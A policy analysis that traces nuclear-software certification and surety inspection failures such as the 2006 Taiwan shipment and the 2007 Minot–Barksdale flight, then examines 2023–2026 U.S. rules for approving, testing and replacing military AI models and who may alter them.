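5. The verifier rebuilds the program, compares it with the delivered file and reports to the Safety Center. The developer has to resolve any discrepancy that affects safety.
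6. After the remaining certification work is complete, the Nuclear Weapons Center issues its summary and updates the certification list. The program office then releases the software through a technical order, a formal instruction to modify equipment.
7. The weapon system verifies the software when a unit loads it.

In step 4, the verifier would probably ask whether the longer wait could delay a safing command after the switch fails. If the system has to make the weapon safe within 150 milliseconds of losing the switch signal, the old setting meets the limit and the new one exceeds it. The same edit that was trivial in the maintenance display is then a safety fault. The length of the certification route depends far more on where the software sits in relation to the critical signals than on the size of the edit.

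Certification can therefore take up most of the schedule for a small change. The U.S. Air Force requires planners to identify the cost and time certification will add as early as possible, while they are still defining what a system has to do. The Air Force evidently allows for release cycles of more than three years, since the employment bar lasts for three years or one release cycle, whichever is longer.

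### The 2024 instruction and the pending rewrite

The 2024 surety instruction, which extended the fourth standard to "digital means", also assigned duties concerning cyberattacks and suppliers. It requires the Defense Intelligence Agency to assess foreign threats to nuclear weapon systems every year and to assess threats from suppliers. The National Security Agency works with the military departments and the Energy Department to find and monitor vulnerabilities in the systems' software, firmware and hardware. The Pentagon's testing office conducts independent cybersecurity assessments during operational testing of new systems. The military departments must report their cyber and supply-chain risks for use in annual surety reports to the president or Congress.

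One purpose of the instruction is to consolidate existing cyber and supply-chain requirements into the surety program. The Department of Defense's announcement described the aim as elevating and integrating the management of surety and cybersecurity risks. Officials who judge a weapon's surety should therefore see evidence that might otherwise have stayed with computer security specialists.

The monitoring duties cover a weakness of the NSCCA. A verifier examines a release at one point in time, but researchers may discover a vulnerability in a commercial chip or operating system years later. Repairs to nuclear critical software must still go through certification like any other change, and the software manual contains no faster route for urgent security repairs. A known flaw may therefore remain in service while the verifier checks the correction, but releasing the correction at once would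 expose the weapon system to a change that nobody independent had examined.

The revised standards take effect only through later implementing rules, and the Air Force's software manual still contains the earlier fourth standard. The delay mainly means that certifiers still judge software against a standard the department has replaced. The software still has protection, because the manual already requires many digital safeguards, such as secure boot and encryption.

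The Air Force has started rewriting its nuclear safety design criteria. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day meeting where more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other government bodies worked on the text. The meeting took place in June 2025 and publication was expected later that year, according to a photograph caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications index still listed the August 2022 text.

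One aim of the rewrite is to give acquisition programs more flexibility. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the Weapons Safety Division, told participants that his team was there to help them field compliant systems "without slowing you down", which suggests that delay was a concern. According to Segura, Lazar also said that the best feedback came from program offices because they have to carry out the rules. Those offices know which requirements are impractical, but they also have the most to gain from looser ones.

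The U.S. Air Force (2026) issued a surety policy directive on 8 January 2026, and the March 2026 change to its certification instruction updated web addresses and references and added an electronic tool for tracking certification. Neither document replaces the detailed software criteria, so the August 2022 rules on independent verification, bit-for-bit comparison and continuous delivery still apply.

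## 2006 to 2014: What surety inspections found and missed

Certification establishes that a design deserves approval, and surety inspections check that units in the field use the approved equipment in the approved way. These inspections did not prevent two serious failures in the 2000s. In 2006 the United States shipped nuclear missile parts to Taiwan, believing they were helicopter batteries. In 2007 an Air Force bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana.

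### How the inspections work

The Defense Department formally calls these examinations nuclear weapons technical inspections, and the Air Force calls its own version the nuclear surety inspection. The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires each military department to inspect every one of its units that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons at least once every 24 months, unless an assistant secretary of defense approves a longer interval. A week-long inspection every 24 months would cover about 1 percent of a unit's days.

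Inspectors examine the condition of the weapons and the unit's management, technical operations, tools and handling equipment, buildings, security, safety, supply and transport. They also examine the personnel reliability program and any special topics that Pentagon officials choose. They evaluate how crews carry out the technical operations. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), an Air Force inspection covers everything from receiving and storing weapons to loading, locking and unlocking them, and making them safe.

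Crews usually demonstrate these tasks on training weapons. They may use a real bomb or warhead only if it is due for maintenance or testing at about the same time. The restriction presumably limits unnecessary handling of real weapons, but it also means inspectors mostly see crews who know that they are being examined and that the weapon is a dummy.

Commanders rely on the inspections when they certify units for nuclear work, so a failure puts the unit's certification at risk. The detailed rules are in an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that is not public, so outsiders do not know exactly which deficiencies cause a unit to fail. Under the 2024 surety instruction, a military department must report any unsatisfactory rating to the assistant secretary within 24 hours of the formal critique, with a detailed description of the deficiencies.

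Because each service inspects itself, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that specializes in weapons of mass destruction, provides an outside check. It oversees inspections at designated units, at intervals the chairman sets. According to the Department of Defense, it also trains the services' inspectors. Shared training should make the standards more uniform, but it may also lead inspectors to overlook the same things.

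### The personnel reliability program

The screening and re-evaluation described earlier are part of the personnel reliability program, which covers everyone who handles or controls access to nuclear weapons, nuclear components or sealed authenticators.

After the 2007 flight, the Air Force commissioned a blue ribbon review of its whole nuclear force (US Air Force, 2008). The review team found that many commanders and administrators considered the program needlessly cumbersome. It recommended a survey to find improvements, but wanted strict compliance in the meantime. It also asked the Air Force to check whether bases with many people in the program had enough medical staff.

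An inspector can confirm that a unit has kept its reliability files properly and done its evaluations on time. This is reasonable evidence that the unit has removed people whose health or behavior makes them a risk. But a trustworthy person may still skip a check that seems pointless, and an inspector could not predict that from a personnel file.

### Seals, signatures and receipts

Tamper-evident seals have a clear use in flight tests. The military tests its weapons with assemblies that look like real warheads and contain many of the same parts, but have no nuclear explosive. Loading a real warhead by mistake would be catastrophic, so the services must verify each assembly at the last practical opportunity before the test. The Department of Defense requires three methods in combination:

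1. Inspectors read the serial numbers on the tamper-evident seals, if the weapon has them, and look for damage or alteration.
2. They check features that engineers have built in to distinguish a test assembly from a weapon, such as engraved markings, electrical connections and internal differences that instruments can detect.
3. They measure the assembly's radiation several times, as close to the test as practical, to confirm that it contains no plutonium or similar material.

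Each method compensates for a weakness in the others. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the assembly since someone sealed it, but that person may have sealed the wrong object. A marking identifies the type of object but could be on the wrong one. A radiation measurement gives direct evidence of the contents and does not depend on earlier paperwork. Like a seal, a hash of an AI model can confirm that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that they hashed the right file.

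For ordinary movements between sites, the services rely on receipts signed by each person who takes custody of a weapon. If every signer also reads the serial number on the weapon, the receipts are evidence of where that particular weapon has been. Without that physical check, a signature is only evidence that the signer accepted what the previous person told them.

### Missile parts shipped to Taiwan

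Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012) reconstruct the Taiwan case in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components*, a study for the Air Force's Air University. In February 2005 the Air Force's supply computer calculated that F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming needed eleven forward sections, the nose-cone assemblies of the Mark 12 reentry vehicle that carries a Minuteman III warhead. The base had one, so the system automatically sent ten more. They arrived in March and the base stored them correctly. Four days later, a manager at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, who had been in the job for three months, decided that F.E. Warren had too many and told the base to send four to a warehouse at Hill run by the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply organization.

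A series of small errors followed:

1. Staff at F.E. Warren put the shipping documents inside the container, as was normal for classified items, but failed to mark the stock number on the outside.
2. Warehouse staff at Hill did not open the container. They never saw the documents, and the container went into the section for unclassified goods.
3. The warehouse did not return the signed receipt, and nobody at F.E. Warren followed up.
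4. When staff later scanned the barcode, the scan failed. They used the container's hazard classification to choose a stock number, which happened to be that of a helicopter battery, and labelled the unopened container accordingly.

In June 2006 the warehouse sent the container to Taiwan, which had ordered 135 helicopter batteries. Taiwanese officials noticed the error in January 2007, but the US government acknowledged it only after fourteen months and repeated requests. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009) dates the discovery to March 2008, when American officials recognized the error.

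The fourth error did the most to hide the others. Someone might have opened an unidentified box, but a box labelled as a battery looked like any other stock. A count at either site could also have shown no error, because F.E. Warren had correctly recorded that four sections had left and the warehouse had a container that matched its label. Someone would have had to compare the two sites' records to find the discrepancy. A database of automated vehicles has the same weakness if a clerk or a program fills an empty version field with the most likely value.

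Surety inspections probably could not have caught this, because they cover units that store, assemble, maintain or transport nuclear weapons, and the warehouse held parts. The Air Force instead addressed the problem through inventory control. It took back distribution of these parts from the Defense Logistics Agency and developed a system to track every item's condition and location throughout the supply chain.

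A third review, the *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management* (2008), approved of this system but found a gap in its scope. The task force, chaired by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, noted that the official definition of nuclear weapons-related materiel left out some sensitive parts, including missile guidance sections and the switches that enable weapons on aircraft by code. Some use-control equipment was therefore outside the strictest inventory rules. The task force recommended adding a category with the same tracking requirements.

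### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot replaced the nuclear warheads with inert payloads, and B-52 bombers then flew the missiles to Barksdale. Each bomber had a mounting called a pylon under each wing, and each pylon held six missiles.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a Pentagon advisory panel under the retired general Larry Welch, traces the error to a change of plan. Staff at Minot replaced one of the two pylons scheduled for 30 August with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work, which still listed the original pair. So the handling crews went to collect one pylon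 that maintenance crews had never prepared, and its six missiles still had nuclear warheads.

The missiles looked the same from outside whatever they carried. A crew had to look through a small window in each missile to identify the payload. Several people should have done so before takeoff:

| Person or crew | Required check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Establish the payload and safety status of every missile inside before any other work starts | Did not check properly |
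| Convoy crew, which tows the missiles | Verify the payload | Hitched up the trailer while the first check was still under way, and did not verify the payload |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payload before accepting the missiles | Signed for them without checking |
| Loading crew | Check the status of each missile after loading | Loaded both pylons without finding the warheads |
| Bomber crew | Check every missile on both pylons | One officer checked a single missile, on the inert pylon |
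| Convoy crew at Barksdale | Verify the payload | Looked through the windows and found the warheads |

The trailer also passed a security checkpoint, where nobody examined the missiles because everyone believed they were inert. After landing, the bomber stood unguarded for nine hours before a crew came to unload it.

All six missiles on the unprepared pylon were nuclear, so checking one missile on each pylon would have revealed the mistake. The number of checks gave a false impression of safety because the people doing them shared a belief, a criticism James Fletcher's study group had made of two-person control in 1961. Each crew at Minot had reason to think that the missiles were inert and that someone else had already confirmed it. The Barksdale crew had presumably heard the same thing, but followed its checklist anyway.

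### Safeguards that had already gone

Several protections at Minot had weakened years earlier. Crews had once signed a formal document at every transfer of custody, after someone had physically verified the serial numbers. The Air Force kept this practice for missile warheads, which regularly left the base for their silos, but dropped it for bomber weapons because they normally moved only within the base. This was sensible as long as the bomber weapons stayed there, but a ferry flight later carried some of them off the base.

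Crews also used to mark inert missiles by putting placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it. No written directive described these markings, and Minot came to use only one sheet of paper, placed somewhere on the pylon. Until at least 1992, the Air Force forbade storing nuclear and inert weapons together. Minot later stored them together because it was short of space, and Spencer and colleagues found no record of when the policy had changed.

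The accounts disagree about what some crews were required to do. The Defense Science Board found that one checklist covered all nuclear-capable cruise missiles, whatever their payload. But Spencer and colleagues write that the crew chief had no obligation to check missiles on a flight that everyone expected to be non-nuclear. They add that he had no training with nuclear weapons, whereas at Barksdale a loading chief with nuclear knowledge signed for the missiles. Some of their interviewees said that somebody had removed a safety check from the loading checklist in the previous ten years.

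This disagreement affects what an inspection could have found. An inspector watching a crew can see it ignore a step on its checklist, but if someone has deleted the step, the crew passes, as the Minuteman crews of 1973 would have passed with eight zeros on the panel. To catch this, the inspector would have to compare the checklist with an older version or ask what the deleted step had protected against.

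The checklist's wording was also a problem, because it told crews to "verify which payload is installed" and some of the people the board interviewed did not think "verify" required a physical check. A military that tells its operators to verify a model version should likewise specify what they must look at, because otherwise reading a label will satisfy the instruction.

### Inspection results before the flight

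In 2003, Air Force units failed half of their nuclear surety inspections, the worst result since the inspections began. Minot's 5th Bomb Wing was among the units that failed, and Barksdale's 2nd Bomb Wing was rated unsatisfactory in 2005. But by 2006 and 2007, bases were receiving ratings of 100 per cent. A commander looking at these figures in the summer of 2007 would have concluded that the Air Force had solved the problem.

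Interviewees told Spencer and colleagues that inspectors had not become more lenient. In the years of poor results, experienced people had often transferred shortly before an inspection and left newcomers to be inspected. Commanders then began to keep their trained people until the inspection was over. The 2003 results may therefore have made some units look worse than they were. The later results showed units at their best, with teams that might disperse the following month.

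Warnings also came from outside the inspections. From 2001 to 2007, Air Combat Command, which ran the bombers, reported 237 nuclear safety deficiencies, nearly 100 of them at Minot or Barksdale. Many concerned routine problems with people or equipment, and the two bases may have had a large share only because they did much of the command's nuclear work. In February 2008, officers told the Senate that no deficiency found in earlier inspections had pointed to the incident.

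That testimony is a weak defense of the inspections. The deviations at Minot had developed over years, in tasks that crews repeated whenever they moved missiles, and the board found that "various levels of inspection activities" had failed to detect them. Inspections that miss such a long-standing habit are not covering everything they are supposed to examine.

### Why the inspections missed it

Welch's explanation was that inspections had become too narrow to demonstrate readiness; Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* quotes him calling their scope "too thin". The main example was the nuclear operational readiness inspection, a separate examination of whether a unit can carry out its wartime mission. A wing could sometimes complete it by preparing a single aircraft. In the 1990s the responsible command stopped these inspections for three years. Welch's panel wanted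 inspectors to evaluate every task needed to prepare the full force of bombers committed to rapid nuclear response.

Schlesinger's task force found that inspection methods differed between the major commands, that inspectors lacked appropriate training, and that inspections were not frequent or comprehensive enough. The blue ribbon team agreed that each command applied the criteria differently. It also reported that a disagreement over standardization had damaged the Air Force's relationship with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which was supposed to check the Air Force's inspectors. One interviewee told Spencer and colleagues that he had briefed an inspection team and recognized nobody on it. The inspector general's staff told him they could not get qualified Air Force people and had borrowed experts from other agencies.

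The reviews traced these problems to a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission. In 1990, four-star generals had worked on nuclear forces every day. By 2007, the most senior officer at US Strategic Command whose daily work was nuclear was one rank below colonel. B-52 crews and weapon handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. The formal course for new B-52 crews included one nuclear session in a simulator and no nuclear training flights. Welch's panel accepted that most of the individual changes had good reasons, such as the end of the Cold War and the demand for bombers in conventional wars, but it objected that almost every headquarters had made the same choice and nobody had considered the combined effect.

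The panel also found that crews had come to regard handling nuclear weapons as an exercise in which they took weapons out, loaded them, unloaded them and put them back. An experienced B-52 commander told the panel that "the nuclear mission is all about procedures", whereas the conventional mission was about results. Most of the people who handled the weapons had never served on nuclear alert, so they had never prepared a weapon that might have been used. Inspections can become the main purpose of such a unit's nuclear work. Spencer and colleagues therefore urged nuclear units to "do more than prepare for inspections".

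Their interviews also suggest that the Air Force discouraged honest reporting. Commanders had punished missile crew members who reported themselves for sleeping on duty, and crews who reported lost tools. In 2010, three years after the flight, a maintenance sergeant at Minot found a dent in a nuclear weapon and began to write a report. His supervisor told him that he didn't have to report every little thing. The sergeant went to the next person in the chain of command, who agreed that he should submit it. These anecdotes, often recalled years later, do not establish how common such behavior was. But discouraging reports could plausibly improve a unit's record without improving the unit.

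The Defense Science Board recommended that the Air Force maintain a "no defects" culture in its nuclear force. A commander can appear to achieve this by reducing either the number of defects or the number of reports, and an official who sees only the reports may not be able to tell which has happened. A force that disciplined every operator who reported unapproved software on its vehicles would have the same problem.

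### The case for the existing system

Air Force officers defended the system before the Senate, testifying that the weapons had been secure and always in the hands of American airmen, that the risk of a plutonium spill was very low, and that about 25 people had failed to follow procedures. The blue ribbon team visited 29 locations, interviewed 822 people, and concluded that nuclear surety in the Air Force was "sound, but needs strengthening".

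The inspections had also found faults, including at Minot and Barksdale. Officials told Spencer and colleagues that Pentagon staff briefed President George W. Bush on the nuclear inspection failures, but that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did not address the issue. If that is right, the people who received the results were partly responsible for the failure.

Defenders can also point out that the Pentagon's manual calls for several layers of protection, so that no single failure is decisive. Pre-arming on a strategic bomber requires a code, so having the missiles on board did not give the crew the means to use them. The check at Barksdale also worked eventually. Welch's panel agreed that the harm was limited to "confidence and careers".

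This is a good argument that a nuclear explosion was very unlikely, but a poor one that the weapons were secure. For much of a day nobody knew where six warheads were, so guards could not give them special protection. The code protects against unauthorized use but does nothing about a weapon in the wrong place. The claim that 25 individuals were at fault is also too narrow. Welch's panel interviewed other crews and found significant confusion over the same procedures, which suggests that a different team might have made the same mistake.

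### Changes after 2008

Many people lost their positions over the two cases. Spencer and colleagues report that the Air Force disciplined or retired three senior officers, including a lieutenant general, over the Taiwan shipment. It held people up to the rank of colonel accountable for the Minot flight, but no generals. The secretary and the chief of staff of the Air Force were later forced to resign.

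The Air Force also reorganized, creating a headquarters directorate for all nuclear matters in November 2008 and activating Global Strike Command, a major command for the nuclear and long-range strike mission, in August 2009. It revised its procedures for moving weapons, put more nuclear material into its training courses, and introduced no-notice inspections. These prevent a commander from assembling the best team in advance, which addresses the doubt about the 2006 and 2007 results. The blue ribbon team had also proposed having one Air Force team inspect every unit, so that all would face the same standard.

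A revised Air Force instruction required signatures for transfers within a wing to restore the chain of custody. The US Air Force review also recommended evaluating portal monitors for tracking weapons. If these are radiation detectors at a gate, as the name suggests, they would detect a warhead regardless of what the crew reported or recorded.

The Pentagon's inspector general followed up on three reviews of the bomber force, which contained 107 unclassified recommendations. By September 2009 the Air Force considered 74 of them closed, including two that it had judged infeasible. The inspector general warned that the momentum would not last without continued money and people. Pentagon advisory panels had already reported declining attention to nuclear weapons in 1995, 1998 and 2006, with few lasting results.

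Schlesinger's task force had called the inspections too infrequent. But Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board: Air Force Nuclear Management Needs Improvements* that a later assessment by the board found progress and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. The two positions are compatible if an inspection's value depends on how well it represents ordinary work. A unit that spends months preparing for announced visits has less time for that work, and each visit gives little information about the rest of the year.

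The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review*, which followed another round of evidence-gathering that ended in December 2012, described the nuclear force as professional, disciplined and attentive to the special demands of the mission. The Pentagon's 2014 manual, which replaced inspection rules from 1996, kept the system in which each service inspects its own units. It allows limited-notice inspections but does not require them.

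The current instruction, from 2024, provides for a review of policies and procedures after a "nuclear weapon incident", which it defines as an intentional act involving suspected hostile, criminal or terrorist activity. Read literally, this definition excludes a mistake like the one at Minot, where a crew moved real warheads by accident. Officials could still order a review, as they did in 2007, but this provision would not require one.

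Outsiders also have less evidence than they once did. In 2017, after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised the inspection rules, the military classified units' inspection grades, both passing and failing. Classification may keep an adversary from learning which base is having trouble. But it also prevents the public from comparing results for the units that hold the weapons today, as it could with the failures of 2003 and the perfect ratings of 2006 and 2007 once those became known.

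## 2023 to 2026: How military AI models are approved and replaced

Nuclear critical software must be recertified after it is changed. For conventional weapons that use AI, the closest equivalent is a Pentagon directive on autonomy, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 rewrite, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves once a person has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has chosen. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September. It could change any of the 2023 rules, including those on replacing software.

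### Which changes need a new approval

Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

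A modified version of an approved weapon has to repeat the process if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the original's and the difference puts it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Whether a new model triggers the process therefore depends partly on how broadly officials wrote that approval. A program office could replace the model many times under an approval for a drone that finds tanks by "computer vision", but any new weights would fall outside an approval that identified the model by its hash.

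The directive does not define "substantially" or set a standard for how specific an approval must be. It also leaves unclear whether new weights count as a change to the algorithms. An engineer could reasonably argue that retraining changes only the weights and not the algorithm, but the weights determine what the weapon identifies as a tank.

Suppose officials have approved an attack drone for finding tanks in open desert. The criteria would probably apply to later changes as follows:

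| Change | New senior approval? | New testing? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model on more pictures of the same tanks | Probably not | Yes |
| Another company's model takes over the same task | Only if officials consider the algorithms substantially different | Yes |
| The model also learns to find mobile radars | Probably, because the drone has new targets | Yes |
| The drone moves to a city with its software unchanged | Probably, because the environment is different | Probably, if the required monitoring detects the change |

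A weapon can therefore need a new approval even though nobody has changed its software. A check of the running version would not detect that need, because the version would be correct.

Many systems do not need approval from the senior officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against objects rather than people. The directive does not apply at all to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or software outside weapon systems, so replacing the model in an unarmed supply truck, even daily, would not breach it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals for urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

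Outsiders cannot tell how officials apply these criteria. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. The department was still sharing little information in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

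### Testing after a change

Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any change to it requires "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible. They also look for new operating states, each defined by a value or set of values that describes the system's status. The Pentagon's testing office can order further tests of each new state. If a change alters the possible transitions between states, the whole weapon may have to repeat operational testing.

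This method suits conventional software better than neural networks. Suppose a drone has four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning to base. If an update lets it go directly from searching to attacking, testers can find the change by comparing the old and new designs. But a new recognition model might keep the same states and sequence while mistaking twice as many tractors for tanks. Testers would need trials with tractors to discover this, and the directive leaves it to officials to decide how many trials are appropriate.

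The directive also treats rapid change as a safety feature. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The Air Force's nuclear rules, by contrast, require even urgent repairs to critical software to wait for certification. That software is small enough to read, so a long examination gives real assurance. Some of a neural network's faults may appear only in use, and a force that could not replace the network quickly would have to keep fighting with a known defect or ground the weapon. However, a fast replacement process could also allow a faulty or unauthorized model to be installed quickly.

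The two sets of rules also balance "always" and "never" differently. Directive 3000.09 defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting mission objectives. The definition expressly rules out never engaging targets in order to reach the lowest possible risk.

### A new model within 30 days

In January 2026 the Pentagon set a much faster pace for adopting commercial models. (It had begun to use "Department of War" as a second name under an executive order of September 2025.) In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) instructed its chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models could go into use within 30 days of public release. The department is to make this speed a primary criterion when it buys models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with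 models that were months or years old, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

The 30-day target concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models on the market. It does not require every weapon program to install a new model within a month. But the strategy also calls for rapid updates at all levels of the military. One of its projects is to develop AI agents, which are models with instructions and tools that carry out a task in several steps, for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It may therefore become harder to distinguish an office assistant from part of a weapon.

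The research organization Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, with each model leading for a median of about seven weeks. A force that took the full 30 days to field each new leader would typically have it for about 19 days before another model overtook it. If certification took a year, about seven newer leaders would have appeared by the time a model entered service. These figures somewhat overstate what a force loses by waiting, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the last one and many military tasks do not need the best model available.

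Frequent replacement also affects everything that people have built on a model. GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, had more than 1.3 million users within five months of its launch, who had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). When the department replaces an agent's underlying model, the agent's configuration changes even if its author has changed nothing. Retesting 200,000 agents within 30 days would mean testing more than 6,600 a day. Computers could run that many tests, but somebody would first have to decide what each agent should and should not do.

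The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". It establishes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could apparently waive the directive's testing rules, although the strategy does not mention the directive.

The case for updating models quickly is strongest when the enemy is also learning. If an opponent discovers which decoys fool a recognition model, the old version becomes more dangerous to the side using it every week, even though it passed every test. The strategy is to update models faster than the enemy can adapt. This works if the new model is at least as reliable as the old one, which the tests are supposed to establish.

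### Putting the testing rules into law

The Barrier Removal Board's power makes it important whether Congress writes the testing rules into statute. The defense authorization bill before Congress in mid-2026 would write some of the directive's rules on fully autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would also require the department to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Investigators could connect an incident to a model version only if the unit or the weapon had recorded the version at the time. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

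Officials and legislators disagree more about what to protect when revising the directive than about whether to revise it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing greater capabilities, new threats and experience from operations in Iran. Senator Joni Ernst was concerned that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace unforeseen when the directive was written. A week after Trump ordered the update, Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied personnel, and asked how the department would reduce the risk if the new text shortened testing.

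Trump's order also requires a review of the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could keep the definitions and approval criteria up to date, but they are too infrequent to check individual models, which the department wants to replace within weeks.

### Who can change a model on a classified network

Trump gave these instructions in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. The agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" the system without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

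The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarizes the rule without the word "materially". Read literally, the summary would require approval even to correct a spelling mistake in a system's instructions. The memorandum allows a supplier to make immaterial changes without approval, but somebody has to judge which changes are material, and the length of an edit is a poor guide to that.

Agencies can satisfy the memorandum "through contractual clauses or other means". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will likely become contract requirements. But a clause can only forbid a supplier to alter a model. A supplier with remote access would still be able to alter it, and the memorandum is meant to remove that ability.

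Whether a supplier can change a military model depends on where the model runs and who operates it. If the government runs its own copy of the weights on a network the supplier cannot reach, the supplier cannot change that copy remotely. If the supplier operates the model and the military sends it requests through an interface, the supplier could replace the model with another version without users noticing. Using a classified network does not necessarily prevent this, because the supplier's cleared staff might maintain the system inside it.

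The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered Claude to intelligence and defense agencies since late 2024 through the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It later rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 27 February 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it,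 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He argued that a company should not intervene in particular operations but should be able to keep some high-level limits on how customers use its models. The Pentagon held that a company's standards should not restrict lawful uses.

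These arguments concern what the military may do with a model, not who can alter one that is already running. The two questions overlap when a developer trains a restriction into the weights, because the model may then refuse a request wherever it runs, even on a government computer with no outside connection. To remove the restriction, the military would need a different version from the supplier or would have to retrain the model itself, and either would produce an untested configuration. Lifting a restriction that exists only in the contract does not change the software.

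On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to use AI from other companies on its classified networks. The list eventually contained eight firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. With several suppliers, the department can more easily replace one that withdraws, but it also has more models to approve and track.

Google's classified agreement reportedly allows any lawful government use. It also contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. The reported terms do not specify who decides when to retire an old model or install a new one. A supplier that cannot veto a strike could still affect it by changing the model that helps select the target.

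The memorandum also requires agencies, where the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to one year. This may deter a supplier from secretly altering a model, but only if the government can detect the alteration.

### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu describe the Anthropic dispute as a problem of "decision sovereignty", a state's ability to keep control of decisions that its armed forces make with help from commercial AI. They divide this into control over policy, the routing of tasks between models, versions, constraints, audit records and final action. Version sovereignty means that the state decides when to upgrade or substitute another model, and whether to return to an earlier version or stay on one version (pinning).

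They list several ways a supplier can influence military decisions without having authority over them. One is version drift, where the supplier updates the model or its safety filters. Even an improvement may change the kinds of errors the model makes or the requests it will answer. An analyst who has learned that the old version tends to overcount vehicles may keep correcting for this after an update has fixed it. A supplier can also threaten to withdraw the service, or may be the only party able to find out why the model suppressed an answer.

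As a remedy, Wei and Shu propose state-owned software that surrounds the commercial models. It would send tasks to the models, apply the state's own restrictions, obtain human approval for consequential actions and log which model version produced each answer. The state could then replace any model without rewriting the rules for its use. They suggest testing a system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

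The argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports it. Wei and Shu also base the design on their own proprietary method, the "Energetic Paradigm", and withhold its details, so readers cannot judge whether it would work at military speed. Their analysis of suppliers does not depend on that method and is more convincing. Buyers of ordinary government software have similar concerns, and Wei and Shu note that public procurement guidance increasingly stresses version control and the right to return to an earlier version.

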